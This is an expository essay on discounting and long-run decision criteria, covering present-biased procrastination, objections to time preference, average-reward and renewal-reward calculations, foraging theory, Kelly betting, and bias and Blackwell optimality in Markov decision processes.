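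People often don't discount at a constant rate. Asked in February, almost anyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. But when April 1 comes, most of us would put the work off until April 15. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), call such preferences present-biased. They use a model that Phelps and Pollak developed in 1968 to study altruism between generations. The agent counts today's utility in full and multiplies all later utility by a factor β, on top of ordinary discounting.

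Suppose a purchase costs 10 utils and returns 1 util a day forever, starting tomorrow. Let β be 0.9 and γ be 0.9999 a day, so the agent discounts very little apart from β. The gains are worth 9,999 utils by the ordinary formula, and about 8,999 after multiplying by β. The agent would much rather buy today than never buy.

But he compares buying today with buying tomorrow. Waiting a day reduces the cost from 10 utils to about 9 in his eyes, saving him 1 util, and loses him one day's gain, which is worth only 0.9. So he decides to buy tomorrow. The next day he faces the same choice and makes the same decision. He never buys, and he loses an endless stream of gains because each day he puts off a cost that he expects to pay the next day.

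In general, an agent who trusts himself to act tomorrow will postpone whenever

c > gβγ/(1 − βγ),

which is about 9 utils in this case. This is the ordinary purchase rule with βγ in place of γ. He behaves as if he discounted by 10% a day, although he thinks of himself as extremely patient about everything beyond today.

He mispredicts his own future behavior. O'Donoghue and Rabin call an agent *naive* if he expects to have no present bias from tomorrow on, and *sophisticated* if he predicts his bias correctly. A sophisticated agent with the same preferences would accept a delay of one day, which saves him 1 util and loses him 0.9, but not a delay of two days, which loses him 1.8. He therefore waits only if he expects to buy tomorrow, and because he predicts correctly, he buys within two days.

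O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, analyze the same kind of purchase, with an immediate cost and an endless stream of benefits, and add agents who are partly naive. They find that severe procrastination in any given situation requires some minimum degree of naivety, but that any degree, however slight, is enough in some situations. In the present example, the minimum is tiny. An agent whose β is 0.90 but who believes it will be 0.91 keeps expecting to buy the next day, and so he postpones forever.

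Their main results concern agents who can choose among several tasks but can complete only one. An agent chooses a task by comparing long-run benefits, but whether he does it today depends on the immediate cost and what he would lose by a short delay. Suppose a task costs 5 utils and returns 0.6 utils a day. The cost is below the threshold of about 5.4, so he does the task at once. If he can also choose the earlier option, which costs 10 utils and returns 1 util a day, he plans to do that instead because it is far better in the long run. But its cost is above its threshold of 9, so he never does it and ends up with nothing. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that this may happen with retirement savings. An employee who would immediately join a plan with a single fund may put off joining one with many.

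For the same reason, people may procrastinate more over important goals than over minor ones, because they make more ambitious and demanding plans for important goals. This result requires all three of present bias, naivety and a choice of tasks. If any one is missing, higher stakes make people more likely to act.

Naive people sometimes fare better than sophisticated ones. O'Donoghue and Rabin also showed that a small present bias can seriously harm only naive people when the cost comes first, and only sophisticated people when the reward comes first. A sophisticated person who should save a treat for later knows that she will give in before the best moment, which makes waiting less attractive now, so she gives in even earlier.

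The go player would not postpone his first lesson if he had the same bias. Suppose he is naive, discounts at 5% a year, and multiplies everything after the current week by 0.9. At first a week of play earns him only 100.8 utils, and missing a lesson would delay his whole course of study, so he takes the lesson. As he improves, a week of play becomes more tempting. After 102 lessons, he prefers to play for one more week and take the next lesson afterwards, and he makes the same choice every week from then on. He always intends to take the remaining 107 lessons but never does, so he earns about 359 utils a week forever instead of 455.

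### The charge that time preference is arbitrary

*Pure time preference* means giving later utility less weight only because it is later. Ramsey considered it indefensible, and many philosophers agree. Henry Sidgwick thought equal concern for all parts of one's life was central to the ordinary idea of rationality. John Rawls held that a difference in time is not in itself a reason to care more or less about something.

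Part of the case against discounting at a fixed rate is how little weight it gives to lives in the distant future. *Chasing Infinities*, a blog essay on discount rates, asks whether to save ten lives today or a million lives in 500 years. Anyone who discounts lives at more than about 2.3% a year must save the ten. At 5%, ten lives today outweigh 392 billion lives in 500 years. The essay also quotes Derek Parfit's example of someone who learns at 21 that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. Even at 1% a year, one life in Cleopatra's time would outweigh hundreds of millions of lives today.

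Lower rates lead to unequal treatment even among people who are alive at the same time. John Quiggin (2012), in *"Future generations" are already here*, considers a 3% rate and generations 25 years apart. A planner who discounts each person's lifetime welfare back to a common date gives people over 50 twice the weight of their children and four times the weight of their grandchildren. James Shearer, a reader, objected that younger people have more years ahead of them. If people live to 75, the remaining life of a 25-year-old is worth about one and a half times that of a 50-year-old, even after discounting. Shearer is right about the total each person has left, but the planner would still give a good year at age 60 less weight for the child than for the parent, because the child was born later.

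These examples involve different people, but the go player is one immortal person, so his discounting can't be unfair to anyone else. The objection to his time preference is that it is arbitrary or imprudent, because his millionth win will feel just as good as his first and he has no obvious reason to care about it less.

One reply is that the player needs no such reasons. On a view that goes back to David Hume, we can criticize preferences for being inconsistent, but not for their content. If the player simply cares less about later wins, and discounts them at a fixed rate, he makes no mistake.

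Callender replies that economists and philosophers disagree less than they appear to. Adam Smith's impartial spectator looks at a whole life from outside and gives a desire no extra weight for being present now. A constant discount rate is impartial in one sense, because the player's own position in time does not affect his choice. If he would take 9 utils this week over 10 next week, he would make the same choice between two consecutive weeks a century away.

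This works only if neutrality means indifference to which moment is the present. Callender acknowledges a stricter version, which also requires indifference to the length of a delay and so rules out discounting altogether. Sidgwick's equal concern for all parts of a life seems closer to the stricter version. The discounter's rate also has a strange consequence for the past. Weights that shrink by a constant factor toward the future grow by the same factor toward the past, so the player should care more about a game he won a century ago than about the one he is playing. Nobody seems to feel this way. Letting weights shrink in both directions from the present would avoid this result but bring back the changes of mind that a constant rate prevents.

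Another reply is that most apparent time preference has other causes. People prefer earlier payments because they can invest the money, because the payer may break a promise, or because they may die before a later one arrives. These are reasons to count a later payoff for less, but none implies that later utility matters less when it arrives.

### Choosing a rate to make the sum finite

Others discount because the calculations otherwise give absurd results. *Chasing Infinities* ends by accepting a zero rate, but raises the concern that this could lead us to sacrifice everything for a vast future. Koopmans defended testing criteria by their results. The 1965 paper describes "logical experiments" that apply various criteria to a simple economy to see what each recommends. When some rates turned out to be unusable, Koopmans suggested that an open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits on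 the autonomy of ethical thought".

One participant in the discussion of Koopmans's paper called this kind of conclusion a fallacy. The participant argued that if time had no beginning as well as no end, positive rates would fail too, because the weights would grow without limit toward the past. Only a rate of zero would remain, so people would have no choice about their time preferences. This argument is weaker for an agent deciding what to do now, who can leave the past out of the comparison because it is the same whatever he chooses. But the participant was right that a difficulty in adding up utilities doesn't show what anyone prefers.

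It is reasonable to reconsider a principle that leads to endless lessons, but the need for a finite total gives little guidance about what should replace it. Any positive discount rate makes the go player's totals finite, but he should take 209 lessons at one rate and 591 at another. If the coffee shop raised its stakes by 6% a year, he would need a discount rate above that growth rate. If it then kept them fixed, a much lower discount rate would be enough, even though his concern for his own future presumably does not depend on the coffee shop's stakes.

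A discount rate can still describe what the player values, if he would accept the trades it implies. At 5% a year, half a util now is worth as much as a full util in about 13½ years. At 0.1%, it is worth as much as a full util in almost 700 years. He can ask himself which of these trades he would accept without thinking about lessons or infinite sums. In the theorem of Bleichrodt and colleagues, the agent's preferences likewise determine a single discount factor. A player who chooses 5% only because it lets him stop after four years is not basing the rate on such preferences, and he could have chosen 0.1% and stopped after eleven.

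## Maximizing utility per hour

An agent who does not want to discount can still get a finite number from an endless stream of payoffs by dividing its running total by the time elapsed. The commenter who came up with the go player example suggested this for choosing between slow and fast play. This method counts a win in a thousand years as much as a win today. Its weakness is that a one-off cost of any size eventually makes no difference to the average.

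### The flow rate

The *flow rate* of a stream is the number that its average approaches as time goes on:

flow rate = limit of (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₜ)/t as t grows without end.

When payoffs depend on chance, u₁, u₂ and so on are expected utilities. *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (Solms, 2021) defines the average cost of running a system in the same way.

The average payoff of some streams never settles. One of the streams that the overtaking criterion leaves unranked pays 1 util in periods 1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31 and so on, and nothing in other periods. Its average is 1/3 after 3 periods, 0.71 after 7, 1/3 after 15 and 0.68 after 31, and it keeps swinging between 1/3 and about 2/3. A cautious agent can use the lowest level to which the average keeps returning (the limit inferior), and an optimistic agent can use the highest (the limit superior). Given a choice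 between this stream and a steady half a util per period, the cautious agent would prefer the steady payoff and the optimistic agent would prefer the stream.

Either version assigns a number to every stream whose payoffs stay within fixed limits, so an agent can compare any two of them. For example, the streams (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) tie at ½. Rearranging finitely many dates never changes the number. Basu and Mitra proved that no formula with both properties can also respect the Pareto principle. The flow rate violates it because an extra util on one date, or on a million dates, doesn't change the limit.

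### Gain per cycle and time per cycle

A game of go is a cycle that starts, takes some time, ends with a payoff and starts again. If the cycles are independent and follow the same odds, the renewal-reward theorem gives their flow rate:

flow rate = expected gain per cycle / expected length of a cycle.

By the law of large numbers, n cycles bring in about n times the expected gain and take about n times the expected length. The n cancels when we divide, so the long-run utility per hour is the expected gain divided by the expected length. *Renewal Processes with Costs and Rewards* (2014), a survey of such problems, adds the condition that the expected size of the gain must be finite. For the go player, the formula gives 0.4 utils an hour for slow games and 0.6 for fast ones, so he should play fast games.

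He has to average the utility and the time separately before he divides. Suppose his fast wins take 10 minutes and his losses take 30. The expected length of a game is then 18 minutes, or 0.3 hours, and he earns 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67 utils an hour. If he worked out a rate for each game, 6 utils an hour for a win and −2 for a loss, and averaged those, he would get 2.8. That is far too high because it gives a ten-minute win the same weight as a half-hour loss.

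Engineers use the formula to schedule repairs. *Optimal maintenance schedule for a wind turbine with aging components* (2020) applies it to the age at which an operator should replace a working gearbox. Suppose, more simply, that a part is equally likely to fail at any time in its first 20 years, a planned replacement costs 1 unit and an emergency replacement costs 5. An operator who waits for every failure pays 5 units every 10 years on average, or 0.5 a year. The best policy is to replace the part at age 10 if it hasn't already failed. Half the parts fail before then, so a cycle costs 3 units on average and lasts 7.5 years, which comes to 0.4 a year. These costs affect the flow rate because they recur every cycle.

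The formula fails if the cycle might not start again. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route through a crowd takes 10 steps, but each trip carries a 1% risk that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points a trip on average and the safe one 80, so dividing by the length of the trip would favor the direct route by 8.9 points a step to 4. But a robot that always takes the direct route will make about a hundred deliveries on average and then earn nothing, so its true flow rate is 0, compared with 4 for the safe route.

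### The price of an hour

If the go player can earn 0.6 utils an hour whenever he likes, an hour spent on anything else costs him 0.6 utils. An activity that brings r utils and takes t hours is therefore worth

r − ρt,

where ρ is the best flow rate he can achieve. A slow game is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 utils, and a fast one is worth exactly 0. If a friend comes by every few days and offers him a two-hour chess match that he values at 1 util, he should make a habit of declining, because two hours of fast go earn 1.2.

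Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025) point out in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* that accepting an activity can change ρ itself. In one of their examples, an agent earns 0.7 units of reward in the 3 units of time between chances at a pursuit that takes 4 units of time and yields 4 units of reward. Without the pursuit, the agent earns 0.23 per unit of time. With it, the agent earns 4.7 in 7 units of time, or 0.67 per unit. Valuing time at this higher rate makes the pursuit worth 4 − 4 × 0.67, or about 1.3. A reward of 1.3 that took no time, received instead of the pursuit, would raise the agent's average rate by the same amount.

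To find the best set of activities, the agent can start by accepting everything and then drop any activity that yields less utility per hour than the rest of the schedule. Dropping an activity raises the average, which may leave another one below it. The process stops when every remaining activity yields at least as much utility per hour as the others do on average.

An agent who maximizes its reward rate can look like a hyperbolic discounter. Suppose the agent searches for 1 minute before each choice between 2 units of food after 1 minute and 3 units after 4 minutes. The small reward gives 2/2 = 1 unit a minute and the large one 3/5 = 0.6, so the agent should take the small one. If both rewards are delayed by another 10 minutes, the rates are 2/12 and 3/15, and the large one is better. A hyperbolic discounter with the weights 1/(1 + d) would calculate the same four numbers and make the same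 choices, but would switch back to the small reward once the 10 minutes had passed. The agent who maximizes the rate has no reason to switch, because the 10 minutes are part of the cycle whichever reward it chooses.

In the experiments that Sutlief and colleagues review, animals behave nearly optimally when they can accept or refuse a single offer, but they are too impatient when they must choose between a small early reward and a large late one. Sutlief and colleagues attribute this impatience to the animals giving too little weight to the time they spend outside the pursuit.

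### When to leave a patch

The best-known example of valuing time at the average rate of return comes from ecology. A bird feeding in a bush finds fewer berries the longer it stays, but flying to a fresh bush takes time. In 1976 Eric Charnov showed that the bird should leave when the rate at which it finds food in the bush falls to the average rate for the whole habitat, travel included, a result biologists call the marginal value theorem. During each extra second in the bush, the bird gathers food at the current rate but gives up food at the average rate, so it gains by staying as long as the current rate is higher.

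In *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026) reanalyzed data from a computer game in which 29 people collected berries. Half the patches started at 34.5 units a second and half at 57.5, and the rate in each fell exponentially by 11% a second. Moving to another patch took 2.8 seconds in one environment and 5 seconds in the other. If ρ is the highest average rate the player can achieve, the player should leave a patch that started at rate r₀ after ln(r₀/ρ)/0.11 seconds. Because ρ also depends on how long the player stays in each patch, both must be solved for together, which gives the following values.

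| Travel time | Best average (units a second) | Stay in a poorer patch | Stay in a richer patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 seconds | 23.8 | 3.4 seconds | 8.0 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 19.3 | 5.3 seconds | 9.9 seconds |

A longer journey between patches lowers the average rate of gain, so the forager gives up less by staying and should stay longer in each patch. But a richer habitat doesn't always call for shorter stays. *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* treats a habitat where all patches are alike and run down exponentially. The best length of stay there doesn't depend on how much food a patch starts with, because doubling that amount in every patch doubles both the rate of gain within a patch and the average rate.

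The people in the berry game stayed longer in richer patches and in the environment with longer journeys, as Charnov's rule predicts. Eight rats that pressed levers for sugar water did the same. In a third task, 39 people collected milk in a game where the mix of patches varied instead of the travel time, and they also stayed longer in the poorer environment. But in all three tasks the foragers stayed too long on average, and the same individual left at quite different times in identical conditions. Staying too long may not have reduced their rewards much. With the short journey in the table, staying almost two seconds too long in every patch lowers the average by less than 2%.

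Geoff Parker estimated the value of time for male yellow dung flies, which compete for females on fresh cattle dung. Parker (2021), in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two "Seminal" Publications*, recalls that a male in the study population fertilized 0.23 eggs per minute on average. By that measure, another minute with the same female is worthwhile only if it lets him fertilize at least 0.23 more eggs. Longer matings fertilize more eggs, but with diminishing returns. The flies' actual mating times were close to the optimum Parker calculated.

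### Why every lesson passes the test

Unlike the forager's repeated travel, a lesson reduces the go player's utility only once. The first lesson takes away 150.8 utils, which averages about 3 utils a week over a year and 0.03 over a century. This average approaches zero as the period grows, while the gain stays at 4.03 utils a week. His flow rate therefore rises from 100.8 to 104.8 utils a week, and it would rise by the same amount if the lesson took away a billion utils.

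The same holds for every later lesson. Once he stops taking lessons, his flow rate is what he earns in each later week. More lessons bring it as close to 504 as he likes, but never to 504, so no fixed number of lessons is best. If he never stops, his flow rate is −50.

Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, consider the main practical defect of averaging to be that it ignores everything that happens while a system settles into its long-run pattern. Many plans with very different beginnings therefore tie for best. One remedy is to break ties by *bias*, the total amount by which a plan's payoffs exceed or fall short of its own flow rate.

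Even infinitely many losses can leave the flow rate unchanged if they are rare enough. Suppose the player wastes 1,000 utils in weeks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. By week 10,000 he has done so 100 times, an average loss of 10 utils a week. By week 1,000,000 the average loss is 1 util a week, and it keeps falling toward zero although the total loss is infinite. A life that ends also has a flow rate of zero, whether it was wonderful or terrible, because the average includes the empty weeks after death.

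### Lessons spaced ever further apart

The player can use this insensitivity to reach 504 by taking lessons in weeks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and playing in between. The share of weeks spent on lessons shrinks to zero, but the number of lessons grows without end and his chance of losing a game approaches zero.

Between lesson k and the next, he plays for 2k weeks and earns 403.2 × 0.99ᵏ utils less than 504 in each of them. Added up over all k, these shortfalls come to about 8 million utils. Each lesson week falls 554 utils short, and by week t there have been about √t of them. His average by week t is therefore below 504 by at most about

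(8,000,000 + 554√t)/t,

which goes to zero. No plan can do better, since no week can bring more than 504 utils.

Lessons at regular intervals wouldn't achieve this, so the gaps between them have to keep growing. A lesson every tenth week would also bring his play close to perfection eventually, but he would always lose a tenth of his time to lessons, and his flow rate would be 448.6. With a lesson every hundredth week, it would be 498.5.

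It is a little surprising that the best plan depends on the date. A stationary plan depends only on the player's present situation, which here is the number of lessons he has had. If the plan has him play this week, he will be in the same situation next week, so he will play again and never take another lesson. Unless he randomizes, his only stationary plans are to stop taking lessons after some number or never to stop, and none of them reaches 504. Solms notes that in problems with finitely many situations and actions, some stationary plan is always at least as good as every other plan, but the go player has infinitely many possible skill levels. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) points out that in problems with infinitely many situations, the best average may be out of reach for every stationary plan, and sometimes for every plan.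 The player could ignore the date if he randomized. If he takes his next lesson with probability 1/(2n + 1) in each week after n lessons, the gaps between lessons grow at about the same pace as under the best plan.

So the flow rate gives the player a best plan, which the overtaking criterion could not, and under that plan he spends nearly all his time at the board. That isn't enough to make the flow rate a solution, because many other plans tie with this one. He could waste 1,000 utils a week for a million years before starting the plan, and his flow rate would still be 504.

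Spacing the lessons also takes a long time to produce a higher average. After 10,000 weeks, or about 192 years, a player who follows this plan has averaged 288 utils a week, while a player who took 209 lessons at the start, the best number at a discount rate of 5% a year, has averaged 444. The spaced plan's average becomes higher only after about 2,800 years. Lessons in weeks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on also have a flow rate of 504, but a player on that schedule comes within 1 util a week of perfect play only after his 597th lesson, in a week whose number has 180 digits.

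The tie with delay is more serious because it recurs every week. Taking one more lesson now and starting the spaced plan next week has the same flow rate as starting the plan today. A player who reconsiders each week can therefore take the extra lesson every time without ever choosing an option with a lower flow rate, and he ends up with −50 utils a week. He gets 504 only if he commits to a schedule and keeps to it for reasons other than the flow rate.

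### Punishments that cost nothing

Indifference to finite losses also changes what people can threaten. Suppose two café owners set their prices every day, forever. If both keep prices high, each earns 2 utils a day. An owner who undercuts the other for a day earns 3. The victim can respond with a price war, which holds the cheat to 0 a day but leaves the victim with −1.

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1976 that players who care only about their long-run average can sustain any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each gets at least what he could secure against the most hostile play of the others. The threats behind these arrangements are credible, meaning that no player would do better by refusing to carry them out. In the example, a one-day price war takes 2 utils from the cheat, more than the 1 util he gained. An owner who cheats at every opportunity alternates between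 3 and 0 utils and averages 1.5 instead of 2. The victim gives up 3 utils by fighting for a day, but his long-run average is still 2, so he is no worse off by his own standard.

Ariel Rubinstein asked in 1979 what happens when players use the overtaking criterion instead. A victim who fights is 3 utils behind at every later date, so he would rather not fight, and his threat isn't credible. To make it credible, the owners need a penalty for failing to punish. If the victim doesn't fight, the other owner wages a price war against him for two days, and the victim loses 4 utils. But the other owner must be willing to fight for two days, so he needs to face a four-day war if he refuses, and the penalty for refusing to fight that war must last seven days. Rubinstein showed that escalating penalties can sustain cooperation, provided that each player gets strictly more than he could secure on his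 own.

Both results support cooperation, but averages make it too easy because nobody minds losing utility to enforce it. Under the overtaking criterion, every util counts, so the players have to give each other reasons to enforce the agreement. Escalating penalties would fail for players who discount at a constant rate, because an owner facing a long enough war at −1 a day would rather refuse and accept 0 a day as his punishment.

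### Wealth that compounds

The go player's winnings add up, but an investor's gains and losses compound. Baumann and colleagues discuss a gambler who starts with $100 and bets on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the stake, and tails takes away 40%. If the gambler stakes everything each time, expected wealth grows by 5% a toss. After two tosses, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, but three of the four are losses.

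The gap widens with time. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical gambler loses about 5% a toss. After 100 tosses, expected wealth is about $13,150, while a gambler with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. Only about 14% of gamblers have more than they started with. If the game never ends, each gambler's wealth shrinks toward zero with probability 1, although the expectation keeps growing.

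Physicists call a process *ergodic* if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories at a single time. Go in the coffee shop is ergodic at a fixed level of skill, because one player's average over many years equals the average of many players in one hour. The coin game is not ergodic, so an agent who maximizes expected wealth reaches a different answer from one who considers what will happen in a single long life.

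John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed in 1956 that a gambler should maximize the long-run growth rate of wealth,

limit of (1/t) × ln(Wₜ/W₀) as t grows without end,

where W₀ is wealth at the start and Wₜ is wealth after t bets. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so this is a flow rate in which the payoff of each bet is the change in the logarithm of wealth. A gambler who stakes a fraction f of his wealth each time has a growth rate of

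½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f),

which is highest when f is one quarter. His wealth then grows by about 0.6% a toss in the long run. After 1,000 tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails he has almost $50,000, and a gambler who staked everything has practically nothing.

The physicist Ole Peters made this idea the basis of ergodicity economics. He argues that economists are wrong to average over parallel histories that no one lives through, and that people do better to maximize the growth of their wealth over time. This leads to Kelly's rule when gains and losses multiply, and to the ordinary average per unit of time when they add up. The go player's gains and losses add up, so the objective is again the flow rate, and every lesson is again worth taking.

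Paul Samuelson made the main objection to Kelly's rule in 1971. If a gambler plays for long enough, the rule will almost certainly make him richer than any other fixed fraction would, but that doesn't mean he should prefer it. After 100 tosses, a gambler who stakes a quarter is ahead of one who stakes everything about 96% of the time. In the other 4%, he is so far behind that his expected wealth is only about $346, compared with $13,150 for the gambler who stakes everything. Someone who values every dollar equally would therefore stake everything, for any number of tosses fixed in advance. Someone more cautious, whose utility is −1/W, where W is wealth, would stake only about an eighth. Kelly's quarter maximizes expected utility for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth.

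Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang made a related objection to ergodicity economics in 2020. They pointed out that expected utility theory doesn't assume that processes are ergodic. It applies to a choice that a person will face only once, where there is no long run to average over. This seems right. The growth rate is a good guide to what will happen to a gambler who keeps betting, but how much he should mind the risk depends on what he wants the money for.

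Like any other long-run average, the growth rate is also unaffected by one-off costs. A gambler who follows Kelly's rule and gives away 99% of his fortune needs about 740 tosses to win it back, but his long-run growth rate is the same as if he had kept the money.

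## Criteria that rank by rate first and one-off costs second

Maximizing the flow rate ignores every one-off cost, while discounting requires choosing a discount rate. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) traces the search for an intermediate criterion. Ronald Howard studied the flow rate in 1960 because total payoffs can be infinite. Two years later, David Blackwell looked for plans that remain best for every discount factor close enough to 1. This work led to rules that compare flow rates first and consider one-off costs only when the rates are equal.

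### Splitting a discounted value in two

Suppose a plan has flow rate ρ. In each period it pays ρ plus some difference, uₜ − ρ, which may be negative. Discounting the two parts separately gives

V(γ) = (ρ + γρ + γ²ρ + …) + [(u₁ − ρ) + γ(u₂ − ρ) + γ²(u₃ − ρ) + …].

The part in round brackets adds up to ρ/(1 − γ). In the square brackets, the weights approach 1 as γ does, so the sum approaches the plan's bias, b. Therefore

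V(γ) = ρ/(1 − γ) + b + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

Blackwell proved this for stationary plans in problems with finitely many situations and actions.

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, give a small example. An agent moves from A to B to C and back to A, forever. The move from A to B pays 3 utils and the other moves pay nothing, so the flow rate is 1. Starting at A, the agent receives (3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, …), which differs from the flow rate by (2, −1, −1, 2, −1, −1, …). The running totals of these differences are 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and so on. They never settle, but the discounted total does:

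(2 − γ − γ²)/(1 − γ³) = (2 + γ)/(1 + γ + γ²).

As γ approaches 1, this approaches 1, which is also the average of the running totals 2, 1 and 0. When the running totals repeat in a cycle, their average is the bias. Starting at B, the running totals are −1, −2 and 0, and the bias is −1. Starting at C, they are −1, 1 and 0, and the bias is 0.

| γ | Flow rate part, 1/(1 − γ) | Remainder from A | Remainder from B | Remainder from C |
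|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.148 | −1.066 | −0.082 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.070 | −1.033 | −0.037 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.007 | −1.003 | −0.003 |
| Approaching 1 | Grows without limit | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The discounted values grow without limit, but the differences between starting points hardly change. Starting at A instead of B gives any patient agent a one-time gain of about 2 utils.

### What a lesson does to each part

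If the go player takes one lesson and then plays forever, his stream is (−50, 104.8, 104.8, …) and its discounted value is

−50 + 104.8γ/(1 − γ) = 104.8/(1 − γ) − 154.8.

The permanent gain raises the flow rate to 104.8, and the one-off cost appears in the bias of −154.8. Ord's hyperreal value for this stream, 104.8ω − 154.8, contains the same two numbers, with ω in place of 1/(1 − γ). If the player also throws away 1,000 utils, his bias falls by 1,000 but his flow rate doesn't change, so an agent who considers both has a reason not to waste anything.

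But bias can't outweigh a difference in flow rate. Suppose one plan's flow rate is higher by g and its bias is lower by c. Apart from the vanishing error, its discounted value is higher whenever

g/(1 − γ) > c,

and for any g above zero and any finite c, this is true once γ is close enough to 1. If the first lesson cost a billion utils, a player would still take it if his weights fell by less than about 0.00002% a year. A player who compares flow rates first would take it at any finite price. Bias matters to him only when he chooses between plans with equal rates, so he has no exchange rate between one-off costs and permanent flows.

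### Bias optimality and further ties

A plan is *bias-optimal* if no plan has a higher flow rate and no plan with the same flow rate has a higher bias, whatever situation the agent starts from.

This rule ranks some streams that the overtaking criterion leaves unranked. The streams (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) both have a flow rate of ½. The running totals of their differences from ½ alternate between ½ and 0 for the first stream and between −½ and 0 for the second, so their biases are ¼ and −¼. The first stream is therefore better by half a util, the average of its one-util lead on odd dates and its zero lead on even dates.

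Two plans can also have the same bias. In an example that Dewanto and Gallagher discuss, an agent chooses between two routes to a situation that yields nothing forever, and both routes yield 2 utils in total. Suppose one yields (2, 0, 0, …) and the other (1, 1, 0, …). Both flow rates are 0 and both biases are 2. The discounted values are 2 and 1 + γ. Their difference, 1 − γ, vanishes as γ approaches 1 but is positive for every γ below 1, so a further tie-breaker can pick the route that yields utils sooner.

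In 1969 Arthur Veinott arranged these tie-breakers in a series. A plan is *n-discount optimal* if, compared with every other plan and from every starting situation,

(its discounted value − the other plan's discounted value)/(1 − γ)ⁿ

has a limit of at least zero as γ approaches 1. With n = −1, the formula multiplies the difference by 1 − γ, which leaves only the difference between flow rates. With n = 0, plans with equal flow rates differ by their biases. With n = 1, the formula divides by 1 − γ, and the route that pays (2, 0, 0, …) wins by 1. Each level keeps the verdicts of the levels below it and breaks some of the remaining ties.

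### Why a finite problem has a Blackwell-optimal plan

A *Blackwell-optimal plan* is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Veinott showed that these are exactly the plans that are n-discount optimal at every level. In a problem with S situations, a plan that is optimal up to level S is optimal at every level.

Such a plan exists whenever the numbers of situations and actions are finite. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof. If an agent follows a stationary plan, the value of each situation is its immediate payoff plus γ times the average value of the situations that may come next. This gives one linear equation per situation. Their solution gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ, such as 3/(1 − γ³) for the agent who starts at A.

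The difference between two plans' values is also a ratio of polynomials in γ, so it is zero either for every γ or for only finitely many. With finitely many situations and actions, there are finitely many stationary plans without randomization, and at least one of them is optimal for each γ. The values of these plans therefore cross at only finitely many points below 1. No two plans change order between the largest of these points and 1, so a plan that is optimal at one γ in that range is optimal throughout it.

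### How patient an agent has to be

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, describe an agent who repeatedly chooses between 1 util at once and 2 utils later. Suppose each choice starts a loop of five steps, with the 1 util on the first step of one loop and the 2 utils on the fifth step of the other. The flow rates are 0.2 and 0.4. An agent who discounts prefers the larger payoff only if

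2γ⁴ > 1,

so the critical discount factor is about 0.841. At 0.8, the later payoff is worth 0.82 utils now and the agent takes the 1 util every time, halving its flow rate. At 0.85, the later payoff is worth 1.04 and the agent waits for it.

The critical factor can be arbitrarily close to 1. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) considers an agent who can stay where it is for a small payoff of ε in every period, or walk for H periods to a place that pays much more. If the distant place pays 1 util a period, the agent should walk when γᴴ is greater than ε. For ε = 0.01, this requires a γ above 0.955 if the walk takes 100 periods and above 0.9954 if it takes 1,000. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would skip the 100-period walk if staying paid more than 0.00003 utils a period.

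Grand-Clément and Petrik show that raising γ gradually until the best plan stops changing can mislead. In one of their examples, the agent can either take 1 util now or gain 6 utils next period and lose 8 the period after. The delayed option is worth 6γ − 8γ², which equals 1 at γ = ¼ and at γ = ½. It is the better choice when γ is between these values, and taking 1 util now is better when γ is below ¼ or above ½. With more periods, the better of two plans can switch any number of times, at any discount factors one chooses.

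They therefore calculated how close to 1 the last crossing point can be. Where two plans cross, a certain polynomial equals zero, and it also equals zero at γ = 1. If its coefficients are whole numbers of limited size, two of its zeros can't be too close together. For a problem with S situations, whose probabilities and payoffs are fractions with a common denominator m and whose payoffs have numerators no larger than R, the critical factor is below 1 by more than

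1/(2N^(N/2+2) × (L + 1)^N), where N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S × R × m^(2S) × 4^S.

This guarantee is very weak. For the two five-step loops, which have nine situations between them, the formula requires a discount factor within about 10⁻¹³² of 1, although 0.85 is enough.

*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gets a much better result by comparing only plans that differ in a single situation, which gives smaller polynomials. Its formula shows that any discount factor above 0.9996 is enough for the two loops.

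They also show that some problems require extreme patience. In one version of their hardest case, an agent can repeatedly buy tickets for 1 util each. A ticket wins only if it survives nine draws in a row, each with a 1 in 10 chance, and the prize is 1 util per period forever. The agent expects to spend a billion utils before winning. The Blackwell-optimal plan is still to keep buying, because the agent is certain to win eventually and its flow rate will then be 1 instead of 0. But the critical discount factor is about one billionth below 1, and an agent with a lower discount factor should never buy a ticket.

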